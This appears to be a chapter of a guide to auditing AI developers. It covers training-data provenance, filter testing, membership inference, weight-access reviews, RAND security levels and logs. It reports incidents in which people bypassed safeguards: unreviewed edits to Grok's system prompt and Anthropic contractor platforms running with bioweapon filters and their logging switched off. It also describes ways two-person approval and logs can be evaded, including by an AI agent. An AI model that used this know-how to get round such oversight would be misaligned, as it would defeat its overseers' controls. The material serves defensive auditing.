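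*Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American lawsuit brought by authors over the use of their books, shows why the source of training data matters. In 2025 the court held that training a model on books did not infringe copyright. It considered Anthropic's downloading and keeping of pirated copies separately, and did not excuse it. The company settled later that year. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

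### The records an auditor should find

Training data passes through several steps between its source and the training run, and each step should leave a record. These records often mention hashes and manifests. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code. A manifest lists every file that staff approved for training, with its hash and its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

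| Step | Record that should exist | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Supplier or web address, date, method, hash of the file | Compares it with download logs, contracts and invoices |
| Licence or consent | The terms in force on the day of collection | Reads the original terms instead of the developer's summary |
| Personal-data assessment | What personal data the source holds, and the legal basis for using it | Checks that staff wrote it before using the data, and looks for personal data it omits |
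| Deduplication | Which copies the software removed and which one it kept | Checks whether the removed copies carried stricter terms |
| Filtering | The rules, their version, and how much each rule removed | Re-runs the filter on a sample |
| Deletion requests | Date of the request, copies found, date of removal | Searches the next run's data for the same material |
| Final manifest | Every file, with its hash and token count | Compares it with what the run read |

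Licence records are often poor before a developer obtains the data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, traced the licences of widely used datasets and found that the sites hosting them often listed no licence or the wrong one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites this audit to show how missing or ambiguous records undermine compliance. An auditor who checks a developer's records against the licence listed on a hosting site may therefore miss an error that appears in both.

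Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, can make licence records less reliable. Suppose a newspaper forbids copying, but another site republishes one of its articles under a free licence. If the software keeps only the republished copy, the record shows a licence that the site may have had no right to grant.

Deleting a person's records from storage does not change any model that has already trained on them. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing whether the company handled erasure requests within the legal time limit. An auditor should also ask which models trained on the data before it was deleted and whether customers still use those models.

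A complete set of source records is weak evidence if they all date from the week before the audit. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI systems and 22 studies of such documentation in use. It warns that details of a development process may be very hard to reconstruct if nobody writes them down at the time, and it found that staff often lack the incentives and resources to do so.

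Outsiders see much less. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. Providers must list the main types of source, including large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but need not list individual works. A rights holder can use the summary to decide what to ask next, and an auditor with access to the manifest can check the summary for missing sources.

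### Tracing documents in both directions

To trace training data back to its source, the auditor picks a document at random from the manifest, finds its source record, and compares the stored text with the original and the recorded terms with the actual licence. Gomez and colleagues describe a variant that starts from a worrying answer by the model and looks for the training data that contributed to it. Many documents usually contribute to an answer, so this variant works best when the model repeats a distinctive passage.

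Sampling gives weak assurance in a large dataset. In a collection of 749,000 documents, tracing 59 without finding a fault rules out a fault rate above 5%, but about 37,000 documents could still be faulty. Licence terms usually cover a whole source, and even a large developer has far fewer sources than documents, so it is better for the auditor to read the terms for every source and use the sample only to check that documents came from the source on record.

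Neither backward tracing nor a sample of approval tickets can reveal what staff left out of the records. The auditor therefore also traces forward from invoices, download logs and the contents of the storage servers, following each source either into the training run or to a record of its exclusion. Only a forward trace would find a folder of pirated books that nobody had yet used for training, and *Bartz* suggests that such a folder can create legal liability by itself.

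### Re-running the filter and reconciling the totals

An auditor re-performs a filter by running the same version on a sample of raw data and comparing the results with the developer's log. If they match, this shows that staff applied the filter as they reported, but not that it catches what it should. To test that, the auditor adds documents that the filter ought to remove. This test has to run on a separate copy of the data, or the model may be trained on the added documents.

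The planted items should test every stage of the filter. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first checks each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and sends it to a more careful classifier only if it contains at least two of them. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage fell below that threshold and got no further review. A dangerous document written in slang or an unlisted language might also escape review. Some planted items should also come from outside the developer, so that the test and the filter do not use the same definition of dangerous material.

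A small invented example shows how the numbers fit together. A developer collects a million documents and records these totals:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000,000 | 1,200 |
| Removed as duplicates | −200,000 | −240 |
| Removed by the filter | −50,000 | −60 |
| Removed after deletion requests | −1,000 | −1 |
| Final manifest | 749,000 | 899 |

The auditor plants 200 prohibited documents, and the filter removes 188. Its miss rate, *m*, is therefore about 6%. The auditor also reads a sample of the 50,000 documents that the filter removed from the real data and estimates that 40% of them, or 20,000, were truly prohibited. If *R* is the number of prohibited documents removed, the number that got through is

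*R* × *m* / (1 − *m*) = 20,000 × 0.06 / 0.94 ≈ 1,280

With only 200 planted items, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence, which would leave about 2,100 prohibited documents. Both estimates assume that the planted items are as hard to catch as the real ones. An auditor still learns more from planting items than from reading a sample of what the filter let through. If 1,280 prohibited documents remain among 749,000, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 43% of the time.

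The auditor then compares the manifest with the run. The training log shows 1,900 steps of 500,000 tokens each, or 950 million tokens. The manifest lists 899 million. According to the training plan, the model read one 40-million-token collection twice, so the expected total is 939 million. To explain the remaining 11 million, the auditor compares the hashes of the files that the run opened with those on the manifest and finds one extra file. An engineer added it after the filtering, and it makes up 1.2% of the run.

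Hashes are necessary because totals can match even when the files differ, either by coincidence or because someone has, for instance, deliberately swapped a file for another of the same length. Any change staff made to the log of opened files must also be detectable.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of reconciliation on a real run. The team repeated the final stage of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published the training data and its order. The stage has 23,852 updates, each with 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 50.0 billion tokens. The team replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with its own documents, checked every inserted chunk against a frozen manifest, and sampled the unchanged chunks before training and each time training resumed. An independent audit after the run verified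 the order of the data and the position of the inserted chunks. This shows that reconciliation is practical when the developer fixes the data order in advance and keeps it.

### Scanning a dataset for prohibited material

An auditor with access to the data can also test the outcome of the collection process by searching for material that should not be there. The best-known example concerns LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to 5.8 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION compiled from the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

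LAION had filtered the dataset before release, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, still found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in it. He used exact hashes, perceptual hashes that still match after small changes to an image, classifiers, and a search for images similar to known ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches where possible.

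LAION (2024) reports that the Stanford count was 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about 0.000017% of the dataset. A random sample of a million links would have had about a 16% chance of including at least one. Thiel instead looked where such images were likely to be. According to an account quoted in the AI Incident Database, he concentrated on links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. He could have missed images the classifier had wrongly rated as harmless, so his count is a minimum.

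LAION withdrew the dataset and later compared all of it with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with Thiel's. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008, and called this total an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images that those organisations already knew about, and LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies of known images. LAION could run the check without opening any suspect links because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023, originally to stop anyone from substituting false images.

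LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out of datasets of this size. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images entering their datasets, so they had some warning. An auditor in 2022 might have learned more by asking staff what they knew was wrong with the filter than by only confirming that it had run.

Lists of illegal images also don't help find lawful images that nobody agreed to share. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset. People had to look for these photos, and they disagreed about the results. LAION says it received 399 links and confirmed private information behind only some of them, but removed all the matches.

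An audit of training data can affect a model's release if it happens early enough. Fortune (2023) reported that Google built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release the model publicly, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

### Whether filtering changes what a model can do

A filter may work as designed without making the model safer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of two filters removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a shorter final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training.

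The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, scoring no better than chance on one form of the test, and the researchers saw no loss of general ability. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

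The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also found filtering less useful against toxic language. They suspect that it works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

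The outcome test also needed checking, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore used a version that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone.

Results for images are less encouraging. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) studies removing all pictures of children from an image generator's training data, using "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. When a small share of child images slipped through the filter, users needed only a few more attempts to generate the stand-in image. Further training could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. The paper concludes that current filters give limited protection to closed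 models and none to open-weight ones.

Model size may also affect how much it matters that a filter misses a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew. It also warns that this trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments.

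An auditor who measures a 6% miss rate therefore still has to test the model. Outsiders cannot estimate the miss rate from published information. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### Looking for training data in the finished model

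When a developer will not share its training data, an outsider can look for traces of it in the model. The most general method is membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and these probabilities tend to be slightly higher for text in its training data. The tester scores a document by how well the model predicts it, then decides whether the score is high enough to suggest that the document was in the training data.

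*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests for whether a document was in a model's training data, using open models whose training data is known. The best tests scored a random training document above a random outside document 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier studies had often reported better results by comparing old documents with newer ones, which let a test succeed by recognising the date. When Shi and colleagues mismatched the training and outside documents, results moved by as much as 42 percentage points, and none of the 15 tests that work without labelled examples was robust.

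Banaei and colleagues tested membership inference under close to ideal conditions. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one of each pair to insert into the OLMo training run. They could then compare the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same data apart from the replaced chunks. Outside testers have no such model for comparison. Even with this advantage, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of documents that were not in the training data. Later refinements raised this to 31.4% at most.

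Whether a flag means anything depends on how many of the suspect documents the developer really used. Let *π* be that share. With a detection rate of 3.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged document was in the training data is

0.038*π* / (0.038*π* + 0.01(1 − *π*))

If half of the suspect documents were in the training data, a flag is right 79% of the time. If only one in a hundred was, a flag is right less than 4% of the time, or about 24% with the refined test. At either of those lower rates, a flag would not justify accusing a developer of using a particular document.

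Related documents also cause false signals. In the same experiment, the model became better at predicting scientific papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was almost twice the effect of inserting a paper. If a model predicts a publisher's journal unusually well, it may have trained on other papers about the same subject rather than on the journal.

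Documents are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. The test detected most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Careful removal of duplicates will therefore make documents harder for an outside tester to detect, even if the developer had no right to use them. The signal also fades during training, and documents from the early part of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

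Testers can detect the use of a whole collection much more reliably than the use of a single document. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give a tester an 80% chance of detecting that a developer used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester with only the published version of the model from before that training stage would need 87 pairs. Both testers need similar documents that the developer certainly did not use, which are hard to find for a model that trained on much of the web.

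Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, provide a method for identifying suspect documents in a collection while limiting the expected share of false accusations. They compare each document's score with the scores of documents known to be outside the training data. In the usual calculation, if *b* of *n* outside documents score at least as high, the probability of such a score by chance is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles and accepts that 10% of its accusations may be false. Under the standard rule that Niu and colleagues use, if only one article stands out, its probability must be 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 outside documents. If 100 articles stand out together, 0.01 is enough for each, and 99 outside documents could suffice. The limit on false accusations holds only if the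 outside documents are of the same kind as the suspect ones. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities and some documents of known status, and may need the developer's help to get them.

A developer that wants to hide its sources can defeat many of these tests. Ertan and colleagues reworded documents without changing their meaning, trained models on the new versions, and found that nine membership tests became much weaker. Some signal remained in certain conditions, but they conclude that membership inference is not sufficient evidence by itself in a copyright dispute. An auditor with the filtering and processing logs could see the rewriting step.

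Extraction gives stronger evidence when it succeeds. The tester tries to make the model reproduce training text word for word, and a long, distinctive passage is hard to explain unless the text was in the training data. A match doesn't show which copy the developer used or how the developer obtained it. A failed attempt is little evidence that the text was absent, because most training text never reappears. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) also objects that such reproductions are hard to trigger and come without a known error rate. It proposes marking documents in advance with a hidden cue and reply. If a model later answers the cue with the reply, it was probably trained on the marked documents. This could help an auditor check a promise not to use a certain source, but only for documents marked before the developer collected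 them.

Evaluators search training data for test questions because a model that has seen them may score well from memory instead of ability. With access to the data, they can check for this contamination by looking for long runs of words that also appear in the test. The result depends on the overlap threshold. Shi and colleagues treated a document as new only if fewer than 20% of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data, whereas an earlier benchmark had allowed 80%. Under the stricter rule, they found no usable new documents for two of the sources they considered. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 terabytes of data for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 documents that they had believed to be new. They acknowledge that paraphrases and shorter overlaps may remain.

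Without access to the data, evaluators must rely on membership inference. They may have more success detecting test questions than copyright holders have detecting their works, since Shi and colleagues found that curated mathematics problems, a common kind of test question, were far easier to detect than other text.

### Cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on

To reconcile a manifest with a training run, an auditor must trust the training logs and see confidential data. Researchers have proposed proofs that would remove both requirements. The simplest is to repeat part of the training. The developer publishes hashes of its data in order and saves the model at regular intervals, and the auditor reruns a random selection of those intervals. If the developer secretly used other data in one interval, an auditor who repeats 5% of them has a 5% chance of choosing that one. Checking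 thoroughly for a small addition therefore takes almost as much computation as training the model. The repeated run may also differ slightly even if the developer is honest. Banaei and colleagues followed the official recipe and still had to allow for differences in execution, and a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes within whatever margin the auditor accepts.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a zero-knowledge proof that a developer updated its model using only batches from approved datasets. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proposal covers fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which a developer adapts an existing model. Related proposals would let a developer prove that the training data included certain records or had certain statistical properties, without showing the data.

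These are all still research proposals, so an auditor of a large model today has to rely on manifests and logs. The proofs also take the approved list of data as given. Even a perfect proof that a run used only the files on the manifest would not show whether the developer had paid for the books among them, so the auditor would still need the invoices.

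## Auditing who can reach models, data and settings

A manifest of approved training files is weak evidence of what a model was trained on if one engineer can add a file to the run without anyone else's approval. Before relying on a developer's records or test results, an auditor has to find out who could have changed or copied the underlying data, model or settings.

### What needs protecting

An access audit starts with the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because a thief would gain the result of the whole cost of training and need only modest computing power and the model's basic structure to run them. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked irreversibly. An unreleased model needs particular care because staff often run it without the filters that the public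 version will have.

Alteration is the greater danger for training data and training code, since someone who can edit either may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. It is also the greater danger for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, because one edited sentence can change a product for all its users within minutes.

Research know-how is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways it can leak, including casual conversation and a glance at a screen. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge among small groups. An auditor can check who belongs to each group, but permission lists don't record what people tell each other.

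Under least privilege, each person has only the access their job requires. Strong authentication, such as a physical security key, means that a stolen password is not enough to log in. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes a strict form of two-person approval, in which nobody has permanent access and anyone who needs it must give a coworker a reason and get approval for a limited time. Expiry dates also help when people leave, because their access ends even if nobody remembers to remove it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials and lingering access among the risks of giving outside evaluators access to a model.

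A limit on outbound data also slows down people who have permission. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second. The security experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work. An auditor should check that the limit applies to the combined traffic of all connections and find out who can raise it.

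### An access review from start to finish

Suppose a developer has five rules for access to the weights of an unreleased model. Each grant of access needs two approvals, people who leave the company must lose access within a day, every service account (an account that a program uses to log in) must have a named owner, AI agents may not have standing access, and any emergency access must be reviewed within three working days. On 30 September an auditor watches an administrator export the live permission list. It contains 212 accounts, of which 168 belong to people, 31 are service accounts and 13 belong to AI agents. The auditor also collects the storage system's history of grants since 1 January.

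| Check | Cases | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| People's accounts against staff and contractor records | 168 | 5 leavers, 2 accounts that match nobody |
| Current people's use of their access in the past 90 days | 161 | 38 never used it |
| Grants since January against approval tickets | 240 | 6 with one approval, 3 with no ticket |
| Sample of the remaining grants, read in full | 30 | 4 approved by the requester's own subordinate |
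| Service accounts against the list of owners | 31 | 9 whose owner has left or changed jobs |
| AI agents' permissions | 13 | 4 with standing access |
| Emergency access against review records | 14 | 3 reviewed late, 2 never reviewed |

All five leavers were contractors. Payroll records don't include contractors, and their agencies had not told the developer that the contracts had ended. The auditor therefore asks the agencies for a list of current workers. The login system had separately blocked three of the five leavers, so the accounts that still worked were those of the other two and the two unidentified accounts. The 38 unused permissions broke no written rule, but they suggest that people keep access they don't need.

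A script can compare all 240 grants with their tickets, but it cannot show whether an approval was meaningful, so the auditor reads 30 of the 231 that passed. Four of the 30 are exceptions, a rate of 13%. At 95% confidence, as many as about 60 of the 231 could be exceptions. The fault is in the design, because the software accepts a subordinate's approval.

A permission list can leave out people who have access through a service account, because anyone who can log in as a program has that program's access. In this example, 161 current staff and contractors are on the list, but 11 of the 26 engineers who can use the account that runs training jobs are not, so 172 people can reach the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have such access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can therefore follow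 its own rules and still give access to more people than some experts consider safe.

If an AI agent works under an engineer's login, the access list shows only the engineer. If the agent can also click "approve", one person may be able to supply both required approvals. The auditor can test this by checking whether the system requires a physical key from each approver. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, but its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

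Emergency access lets an on-call engineer in without approval when something breaks at night. A second person checks the grant only in the later review, so the two-person rule failed completely for the two sessions with missing reviews, one of which lasted 31 hours.

Gomez and colleagues give a layout for reporting audit findings. Filled in for the most serious problem here, it might read:

| Part | Text |
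|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | On 30 September, five former contractors and two unidentified accounts had permission to read the weights. Four of the seven accounts still worked. Since 1 January, 9 of 240 grants had taken effect without two approvals. |
| Impact | Any of the four working accounts could have copied the model. Download records begin on 1 April, so we cannot rule out earlier copying. |
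| Recommendation | Close all seven accounts now. Connect the contractor register to the login system. Make the storage system refuse any grant without two approvals. |
| Management response | Agreed. We closed the accounts on 2 October and will complete the other changes by 30 November. |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure security |

The finding includes the period, the counts and the limits of the evidence, so another auditor could repeat the work. It does not cover whether anyone stole the model, which auditors would have to determine from logs of what each account did.

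### Matching the tested model to the released one

Evaluators test a different copy of a model from the one customers use. Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that a model refuses dangerous requests. On 5 March the developer trains it further so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, and on 10 March it releases the retrained model under the same name. The evaluator's finding was correct for the version tested, but customers cannot use that version.

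Gomez and colleagues suggest using cryptographic hashes to check that the deployed model is the version that was evaluated. The evaluator records the hash of the weights at the time of the test, and the auditor compares it with the hash of the weights on the live servers. If the hashes match, the files are identical for practical purposes. A mismatch may be harmless, because developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and any compression changes the hash. The auditor then needs a record of every step from the tested file to the released one, and the evaluator should repeat at least some tests on the compressed version. Gomez and colleagues also suggest that auditors search the history of the training code for unauthorised or undocumented changes.

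A matching weights file on a server does not prove that the server used it to answer customers. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built a prototype that checks, on its live service, that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing the internal traffic that carries model outputs, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. If the method proves reliable, auditors could test the running service instead of a stored file.

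The system prompt, the filters, the tools a model can use and the switches that turn safeguards on or off can all change while the weights stay the same. A useful match therefore also covers a release record with a hash or version number for each of them.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that an unreviewed prompt change can alter a chatbot's answers. In February 2025, its chatbot Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported. Users, who could read the prompt, found the instruction. In May, Grok began raising theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat,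 xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said that someone had circumvented its existing code review.

xAI's change control failed in both February and May. By the company's own account, a single employee could release a new prompt to the public in February, and a change in May bypassed the existing review process. An auditor who sampled only approved changes would have missed both incidents, but comparing every version of the live prompt with the review records would have revealed them. Between February and May, an auditor could also have submitted a harmless change without review to test whether the system blocked it.

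After the May incident, xAI promised further checks and began publishing its prompts. Outsiders can check the published prompts for bad instructions, but this is useful only if they are the prompts in use, which someone with server access has to confirm.

### Access failures confirmed in 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes two failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, both on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. First, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Second, Anthropic left the vetting of these people to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less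 capable attackers the filters were meant for. The company's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

In this case, a setting reached people it was not meant for, and nobody noticed for eleven months. An auditor could have found the problem by listing every route into the model and comparing the safeguards on each. Making the list would have been the hard part, because Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover these platforms as a source of risk, and an auditor who started from that report would have left them out too. Starting from the total traffic to the models would have worked better, because 133 million exchanges would have been hard to miss. After this gap was found, Anthropic considered it more likely that similar ones existed.

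In the other case, a few contractors obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access without the biological filters to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. An access review would have looked for a key that gave access to more models than its holders needed, but it might have come too late. If a faulty permission lasts three weeks and the developer reviews access every 13 weeks, there is only a 23% chance that a review happens in that time, so short-lived faults call for automatic daily checks.

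Access controls also have to cover the developer's partners. After incidents in outside organisations' test environments, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. An auditor who examines only the developer's own systems cannot tell whether partners follow these practices.

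### RAND's security levels and developers' promises

To judge whether a set of controls is strong enough, an auditor needs to know which attackers it should stop. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of access measures | Examples of testing |
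|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor login | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, physical security keys | External reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, software that makes copying difficult | Continuous penetration tests, including tests of insider threats |
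| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Limits on output built into hardware | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and offered the levels as a guide rather than a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer has put the SL4 measures in place, but this doesn't confirm that the weights are safe from the attackers named in SL4's definition. Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for weak security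 in another, since an attacker could steal a second copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server.

Developers' commitments to such security levels have become more conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation alone. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3. The company's report on those protections describes security against non-state attackers, including two-person authorisation and limits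 on outbound data.

The company also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. An auditor could test that only with the complete list and an agreed meaning of "strong majority". In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to move some systems that run its models into such environments soon, although it had not focused on matching physical security.

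Thiergart and colleagues, members of a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Their design allows only tested and signed code near the weights and caps outbound data so tightly that developers would have to move larger amounts on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft gives auditors specific measures to check, but it is a proposal and does not bind any company.

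The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a threshold, an auditor can report which controls exist but has no standard to measure them against.

### Penetration testing

Penetration testing checks whether access controls work in practice. A developer hires skilled people to try to break in, and they may find problems that no permission list shows, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a way around the approval system.

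A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a usable route to the weights exists or doesn't, and that the testers would find an existing route 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that a route exists is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

If the testers would find such a route only 20% of the time, the probability is still 44%. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the auditor must estimate it from the terms of the test: how long it lasted, which systems the developer excluded, whether the security staff knew about it, and whether the testers started outside the company or with an ordinary employee's account. Testers who start outside and never get in have not tested the two-person rule. RAND's SL3 therefore calls for an elite outside team, with access to the system's design and code, to test for insider threats.

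The access review checks accounts that testers usually don't, because testers need only one way in and have little reason to list the other six stale accounts once one has worked. But the review can miss an unpatched server that exposes the weights, even when every grant has two proper approvals. An auditor who has both kinds of evidence can use one to direct the other, for example by giving the testers the nine service accounts without an owner as a place to start. The testers should try again after the developer has fixed what they found.

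Penetration testing gives little assurance against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues design for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge. No developer can hire a team like that for a test, so a claim to withstand such an attacker has to rest mostly on the system's design and on evidence that staff never made exceptions to it.

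## Auditing logs

To show that staff never made an exception to a security rule, a developer has to produce records of what they did. Most of these records are logs, files to which software adds an entry each time something happens. Logging is itself a process control, because staff may take more care when they know their actions are logged, and investigators need the logs to contain an incident. Logs also supply the evidence for most other controls. For example, an access review relies on the storage system's history of access grants, and an auditor who compares a training run with its manifest relies on a record of the files the run opened.

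A defect in a log weakens every conclusion drawn from it. Suppose an auditor samples 59 access grants from a log, finds no exceptions and concludes that fewer than 5% broke the rule. If the log omits 10% of grants, that conclusion applies only to the other 90%. If all the missing grants broke the rule, the true rate could be as high as 14.5% (the missing 10%, plus 5% of the remaining 90%). Even if the auditor examined every entry and found no exceptions, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

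### What a developer logs

| Log | What an entry should contain | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Files opened, code version, settings, copies of the weights saved | Checking which data went into a model |
| Configuration changes | Old and new setting, who changed it, who approved it, time | Checking that safeguards stayed on after testing |
| Access | Account, file or system, action, refused attempts | Finding out who could have copied or altered something |
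| Model inputs and outputs | Text, model version, customer account, filter results | Reconstructing how someone used a model |
| Agents' actions | Commands, websites, files, the person who started the task | Finding out what an AI agent did outside its assigned work |

Engineers mostly write logs to find faults and measure performance, so the logs may omit what an auditor needs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, chosen because their code or discussions showed some concern for matters such as privacy and fairness. Many of the programmers used specialised tools for these purposes, but the projects did not log the resulting measurements, such as whether a model treated different groups equally. Large AI companies may log more than public projects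 do, but an auditor still has to decide what information is needed and check that the logs contain it, because even an enormous volume of logs can omit it.

### Five properties and how to test them

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a log captures. Gomez and colleagues' system-level audits would check this on live systems by having the auditor perform a known action, such as opening a harmless file stored beside the weights, and look for the entry. The staff who run the log should not know which actions are tests. Gaps tend to affect whole access routes. A developer might log every request through its public service and none through an internal tool, so trying every route once is better than sending fifty requests through one. Comparing the log's total with the servers' own counters can reveal a route that nobody listed. If the counters show a million requests in a day and the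 log has 960,000, the auditor would need to trace the missing 40,000.

The failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months, was partly a logging failure. The Next Web reported that the setting that switched off the blocking also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic or sending it to reviewers. A reviewer would have seen no flags, just as if the contractors had never asked for anything dangerous. An auditor could have exposed the fault by using a contractor's account to send one request that should have been flagged. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for recording the basis of AI answers that would make such gaps easier to notice, because software would have to record an unavailable measurement as unavailable, with a reason, and never as zero.

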